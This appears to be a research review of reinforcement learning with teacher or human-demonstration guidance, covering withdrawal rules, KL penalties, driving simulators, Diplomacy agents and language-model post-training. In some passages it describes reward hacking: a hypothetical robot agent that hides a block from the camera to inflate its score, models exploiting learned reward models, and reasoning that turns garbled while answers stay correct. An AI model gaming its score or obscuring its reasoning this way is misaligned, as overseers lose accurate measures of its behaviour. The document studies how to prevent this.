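Given a fixed amount of practice on nine task variants, agents with this guidance averaged 78.1% success, compared with 34.2% for agents without a teacher. A version with the same shut-off rule that copied the size of the teacher's movements as well as their direction reached only 35.3%, so the way the agent used the suggestions mattered. The benefit of shutting them off is less certain, because the researchers didn't test direction-only guidance that stayed on throughout.

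Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, trained a simulated car to change lanes on a motorway. The teacher was a driving policy from a simpler environment. It takes over for the rest of an episode when the safety cost, which measures how closely the car follows or precedes other vehicles, exceeds a threshold $\tau$. After each epoch, the threshold changes by

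$$0.5\,(0.05 - \hat r),$$

where $\hat r$ is the recent share of steps on which the teacher drove. If the teacher drove on 1% of steps, the threshold rises by 0.02 and the student gets more freedom. If it drove on 25%, the threshold falls by 0.1.

This loop can reinforce itself, because a higher threshold means fewer takeovers even if the student drives no better, and fewer takeovers raise the threshold again. A falling intervention rate is therefore weak evidence of progress unless the threshold stays the same during the measurement.

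The method also includes what this report calls a surrogate reward, $\beta \ln \pi_T(a|s)$. Its weight $\beta$ rises while the student's measured safety cost exceeds the limit and falls when the student complies. In medium traffic, the final student earned an average reward of 47.34, compared with 30.37 for the teacher, and both crashed in 1% of episodes. Without the surrogate reward, the student's average reward hardly changed, at 47.23, but its average safety cost rose from 0.11 to 0.19. Replacing the adaptive intervention rule with a fixed one raised the crash rate to 6%. When a surrogate reward is mainly for safety, the safety record seems a better guide to setting its weight than the task reward.

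### What the scores have to measure

All the rules that track success depend on a task score that the agent can't inflate. Suppose a camera counts a block as lifted whenever the gripper hides it from view. An agent that learns to cover the block will appear to catch up with its teacher, and GATS will withdraw the guidance just as the agent learns to do this. Testing the teacher with the same camera doesn't correct the error, because the teacher really lifts the block, so the flaw doesn't raise its score. Even an accurate score can leave out something the teacher cared about (see the next section).

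The score also has to be precise, because GATS withdraws the teacher permanently once the agent matches it. GATS averages the score over 640 attempts, 128 in each of five updates. An engineer with a real robot might have only 20 attempts per check. If the teacher succeeds 75% of the time and the agent's true rate is 60%, the agent has a 13% chance of matching the teacher in any one check. Over ten checks with new attempts, the chance that it does so at least once is about 74%, and the teacher would then be withdrawn when its weight should still be 0.2. Averaging several checks, or requiring two good ones in a row, makes early withdrawal much less likely.

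The teacher's score must come from the same kind of test as the agent's. The 3B teacher in the GATS experiments had a reference score of 0.59 on WebShop during training but succeeded on 50% of the evaluation tasks. An engineer who compared the agent's training score with the teacher's evaluation score would reduce the teacher's weight to zero when the agent reached 0.50, when the weight should still be 0.15.

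Human recordings make this harder because people often discard failed attempts. If a person succeeded in 30 of 50 attempts and the engineer kept only those 30, the success rate calculated from the recordings would be 100% instead of 60%. When the agent reached a 60% success rate, the guidance would still have a weight of 0.4 instead of zero, and the weight would reach zero only if the agent succeeded every time. The engineer should log the failures too, even if the predictor doesn't train on them.

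It is less clear whether the reference score should be the person's or that of a policy cloned from the recordings. Suppose the person succeeds 95% of the time and the clone 40%. When the agent also succeeds 40% of the time, GATS gives a weight of 0.58 if the reference is the person and zero if it is the clone. The guidance comes from the clone, which is a reason to use the clone's score. But agents trained on CSIL's coherent reward have far surpassed the clones it was derived from, so it may be too early to withdraw the guidance when the agent matches the clone. Neither the GATS nor the RetireOPD experiments included human recordings, so an engineer would have to try both references.

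## When the human's influence should stay

Whether the surrogate weight should fall to zero depends on what the task reward leaves out. If every policy that maximizes the task reward also behaves as people want, the demonstrations only speed up learning, and the engineer can withdraw them once the agent is competent. But the teacher's actions may also reflect conventions and caution that the task reward omits, such as which side of the road to use, how much room to leave, or how to move so that others can predict the agent's movements. Withdrawing the demonstrations then removes the only training signal for these behaviors, and the task score doesn't measure whether the agent still follows them.

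### A driver rewarded only for arriving

Suppose a simulated car gets a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and 0 otherwise, with a discount of 0.99 per step. At a junction, it can wait for another car and arrive after 60 steps, or cut in and arrive after 40. The discounted return is 0.55 for waiting and 0.67 for cutting in, so an agent that learns from the task reward alone will cut in, even though the teacher waited 95% of the time.

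Now add a KL penalty with weight $\lambda$ towards a cloned policy, which contains a surrogate reward with the same weight. As in CSIL's derivation, the best policy multiplies the clone's probabilities by $e^{Q/\lambda}$, so the odds of waiting are

$$\frac{\pi(\text{wait})}{\pi(\text{cut in})} = \frac{0.95}{0.05}\,e^{-0.12/\lambda} .$$

The agent waits 85% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$, 63% at 0.05 and less than 5% at 0.02. If both choices took 60 steps, it would wait 95% of the time at any positive $\lambda$. Every mixture of the two choices would be equally good only if $\lambda$ were zero.

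A very small weight on the learned reward can determine what the agent does when the task reward is neutral, such as which side of an empty road it uses, although it may take a long time to have an effect. When breaking a convention earns the agent more task reward, the weight has to be large enough to offset that gain.

### Diplomacy and the missing people

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone moves at the same time. Units can support other players' units, and a player without allies rarely does well. In the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

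In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue that an agent can't learn to cooperate with people by practicing against copies of itself. Many conventions for cooperation would work, but people use only a few, and agents that train together may settle on others. For example, agents that developed a language from scratch would almost certainly not end up with English.

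Their agent, Diplodocus, looks for good moves under the utility

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \Vert \tau),$$

where $u$ is the expected score and $\tau$ is a frozen clone of human players. When it predicts what all the players will do, it draws $\lambda$ from values between 0.0001 and 0.1. It then chooses its own move with $\lambda = 0.0001$, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01. If a win is worth 1, preferring a move that the clone considers a thousand times less likely costs 0.69 at the highest weight and 0.0007 at the lowest. Diplodocus therefore expects the others to play like people but is nearly free to play differently itself.

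Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus-Low, trained with weights of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High, trained with weights of 0.01 and 0.1. The table gives their average scores against a mixed group of programs and in a tournament with 62 people, where each game had one program and six people. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%.

| Agent | Human influence | Against programs | Against people |
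|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | KL penalty | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | KL penalty | 28% | 27% |
| BRBot | Trained against clones, no penalty on its own play | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Started from a clone, then no penalty | 15% | not tested |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

DNVI is the closest example of withdrawing the human's influence. It started from human play, trained without a penalty for departing from it, and finished only slightly ahead of DORA, which had never used human data. It also became worse at predicting human moves during training. DNVI and Diplodocus trained with different search methods, so the missing penalty may not explain the whole gap between them.

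The tournament results are less precise, with a standard error of about 4 points after 50 games per agent. They show a clear difference between Diplodocus and DORA, but Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between Diplodocus and BRBot is not clear. There is also no clear winner between the two versions of Diplodocus. Three expert players reviewed anonymised games and each named one of the two versions as the strongest agent, but one expert rated Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another rated it "very weak".

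Demonstrations can remain useful even when the task reward is complete. In Diplomacy, the score already measures what a player wants, but the demonstrations still helped because the practice games contained no people. Removing the human's influence is therefore safe only if the reward is complete and the agent practises in conditions like those it will meet later. BRBot's results fit this explanation. It had no penalty on its own play, but it practised against imitations of people and did much better against people than DORA did.

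### Driving among people

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, tested a driver almost exactly like the one in the junction example. Their simulated cars earned a reward of 1 for reaching a destination within 80 steps and nothing otherwise. The simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road. The researchers left out rewards for keeping a distance or following the rules, so that these habits would have to come from the human data.

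They cloned 30 minutes of human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. All the cars in a scene then learned together, and training minimised

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \Vert \pi),$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss of the ordinary learning algorithm. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in Diplodocus. It penalises an agent heavily for abandoning something the clone does, but hardly at all for occasionally doing something the clone never does. If the clone always waits and the agent cuts in 1% of the time, the divergence is only 0.01.

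The table shows results on the 200 training scenes at $\lambda = 0.06$. "Recorded traffic" means the policy drove one car while the other cars replayed recorded human driving. The last column shows how far the agents strayed from the human drivers' paths.

| Policy | Reached goal, among copies | Crashed, among copies | Crashed, in recorded traffic | Deviation from human paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
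| Clone | 50.2% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 0.31 |
| Task reward only | 93.4% | 4.0% | 24.2% | 1.32 |
| Task reward and KL penalty | 93.4% | 3.0% | 10.1% | 0.54 |

The two trained agents look about equally good among copies of themselves, but in recorded traffic the penalty cut crashes by more than half. On 10,000 new scenes, it lowered the crash rate from 27.3% to 14.7%. A withdrawal rule such as GATS, with the clone as its reference, would have removed the penalty when the agent reached a 50% goal rate, because goal rates don't reflect these crashes.

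Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried nine penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.2. As the weight rose, more cars left the road because they copied more of the clone's mistakes. At 0.06, the agents corrected many of those mistakes but not all. In a repeat on 50 scenes with ten random seeds, agents driving among copies of themselves reached their goals 91.1% of the time with the penalty and 93.6% without it. They also crashed slightly more often with the penalty.

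Part of the benefit again seems to come from information about other drivers. Agents without a penalty had a crash rate of 12.6% in recorded traffic when they had practised in it, about half the 24.2% for those that had practised among copies of themselves. But recorded cars can't react, which limits this kind of practice.

### Longer training with the same half hour

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with 20 billion steps of practice instead of 140 million. They also subtracted 1 for a crash or for leaving the road. The weight stayed at 0.075 throughout. The table gives results on 10,000 new scenes with recorded traffic. In a clean arrival, the agent neither crashes nor leaves the road.

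| Human driving data | Clean arrivals | At-fault crashes | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault crashes by two thirds, but more cars left the road, so the share of cars that arrived without incident hardly changed. An engineer who looked only at that share would have seen no reason to keep the human data.

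Driving style changed much more. Agents without the penalty finished in 38 steps on average, and those with it took 64. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that discounting favors arriving as early as possible, whereas people only want to arrive on time. The agents with the penalty also kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions. Their realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 on a benchmark that compares simulated driving with recordings, and more human data didn't raise it further.

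The remaining crashes also seem to have been milder. The share of at-fault crashes with a change in speed above 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The exact figures need checking, because the paper gives an average change in speed of 2.10 metres per second for the agents without a penalty, but the shares it reports at different speeds imply an average of at least 2.5.

On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, even the agents with the best-performing anchors caused crashes 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. Neither driving study tested the agents with live drivers. They show that a small permanent penalty is better than none for driving among people, but neither lowered the penalty's weight during training, so they don't show whether it could start higher and fall to a minimum.

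### A KL penalty or a bonus for likely actions

The form of the human influence matters as well as its weight. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers with a larger model of human driving as the predictor, and compared a KL penalty with the log-probability reward, $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)$. In the table, path error is the distance between the recorded path and the closest of several simulated ones.

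| Training signal | Realism | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.43 |
| Goal reward and log-probability reward | 0.69 | 21.05 |
| Goal reward and KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.08 |
| KL penalty, with penalties for crashing and leaving the road | 0.74 | 4.73 |
| The same, plus log-probability reward | 0.74 | 4.68 |

The log-probability reward alone didn't improve realism, and it increased the path error. It made the agents' actions more probable but less varied. Chang and colleagues suggest this happened because people drive in many different ways, so always favouring the most likely action doesn't reproduce their behaviour. The entropy term in the KL penalty preserves this variety.

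With the KL penalty, the agents no longer needed a reward for reaching the goal. The predictor didn't have to be very good either, since one with a realism score of 0.64 still produced agents that scored 0.73. These results are good evidence against using a bare log-probability bonus to preserve human conventions, but they are less relevant to using one temporarily to help an agent reach its first success.

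### Language models and checkable problems

Developers face the same choice when they train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference model as contributing fluency and a tendency to follow instructions and give reasonable responses. Checking the final answer doesn't measure any of these qualities.

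*DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system, drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning, so restricting that movement is unnecessary. It also replaces the learned reward model, which a language model can exploit, with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) tested removing the penalty on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with three versions of the reward. The performance gap was "relatively small" in each case. Removing the penalty had opposite effects depending on which part of the reward dominated, so the test doesn't show a general gain from dropping it.

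*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for keeping it. When a reward only distinguishes right from wrong, many policies earn the maximum, and the penalty selects one of them. Suppose the reference model gives a readable correct answer 20% of the time, a garbled correct answer 1% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. As the weight of the penalty approaches zero, the best policy gives only correct answers and keeps the 20-to-1 ratio between readable and garbled ones. At exactly zero, a policy that gives only garbled correct answers is just as good, which is the same kind of tie as the one at the junction.

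*Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives practical reasons for penalising drift from a reference model in long training runs. The penalty keeps the model's outputs varied, stabilises learning and reduces overfitting to misleading rewards. However, it can come to dominate training until the model hardly improves. The remedy is to periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained.

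Resetting is a way of fading the original reference. If each stage reaches its best policy, then after $k$ stages

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{kR(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $R(y)$ the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. This equals a single stage with weight $\beta/k$. In the example, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $\beta = 1$, one stage raises accuracy from 21% to 42% and five stages raise it to 97.5%.

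In theory, the 20-to-1 ratio stays the same after any number of resets. In practice, training introduces errors, and each reset makes the latest ones part of the new reference. If every stage doubled the odds of a garbled answer over a readable one, garbled answers would outnumber readable ones after five stages, and the penalty would no longer pull the model back to its original behavior.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a fixed reference must pull the model only weakly if the model is to improve much, and that a weak pull doesn't stop the model from losing good responses it could originally produce. Resets keep those responses available and still lead to the best policy, provided that each stage is accurate enough. This guarantee covers only responses that earn a high reward, so it doesn't protect habits that don't affect the reward.

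In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), resets also did better than a schedule that lowered the weight to $\beta/i$ in stage $i$, which in turn did notably better than a fixed weight. The paper attributes the resets' advantage to keeping the model near the good region found in the previous stage. These tests used a reward learned from human feedback, so the results may not carry over to problems whose answers can be checked.

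There is much less evidence about readability. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for catalyst research, keeps the penalty to prevent "language degradation, format drift" and exploitative outputs. This explains the design but doesn't show how well people can follow the model's reasoning. *Self-Aligned Reward* reports accuracy and length, but neither would show if the reasoning became harder to read while the answers stayed correct.

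Dropping the penalty is therefore reasonable when only the answer matters. If people need to read the reasoning, stable accuracy alone does not justify dropping the penalty. Developers should have readers compare samples from models trained with and without it, or test whether those readers can find errors deliberately added to the reasoning.

### Three ways to keep what matters

**A minimum weight** is the simplest remedy and has the most direct support. Both driving studies by Cornelisse used a small constant weight, and their agents were safer in recorded traffic than agents without one. But the right value depends on the scale of the task reward. In the junction example, a weight of 0.077 makes the agent wait 80% of the time. If the engineer raised the reward for arriving from 1 to 10 and kept the same weight, the agent would almost never wait.

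**A separate constraint** avoids this problem. The engineer requires the agent to wait at least 80% of the time, and the training program raises the weight whenever the agent falls short. With the larger reward, the weight would settle at 0.77. The constraint should apply to the behaviour that matters, because an agent can stay within a general limit on KL divergence and still do something unwanted, as the silent tutor did. The closest example is Huang and colleagues' simulated car, whose surrogate weight followed its safety cost. They didn't compare this adaptive weight with a constant one.

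**Adding the missing concern to the task reward** is best when someone can name and measure it. Crashes are an obvious case, and Cornelisse and colleagues added a penalty for them in 2026. Conventions are harder to list. GIGAFLOW, a driving system trained without human data, needed nine separately tuned reward terms and random variation in its simulator to produce natural, cautious driving. Cornelisse and colleagues consider this approach laborious and brittle, but they didn't run GIGAFLOW in their tests, so the comparison is mainly about effort.

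Of these remedies, the evidence favours combining task-reward penalties for harms that the engineer can measure with a small permanent KL penalty for conventions that nobody can fully list. In the 2026 driving experiments, the human data reduced at-fault crashes even when the reward already penalised every crash. An engineer should choose the KL penalty's weight using a measure that isn't part of the agent's practice, such as at-fault crashes in recorded traffic, and check that other failures, such as leaving the road, don't increase.
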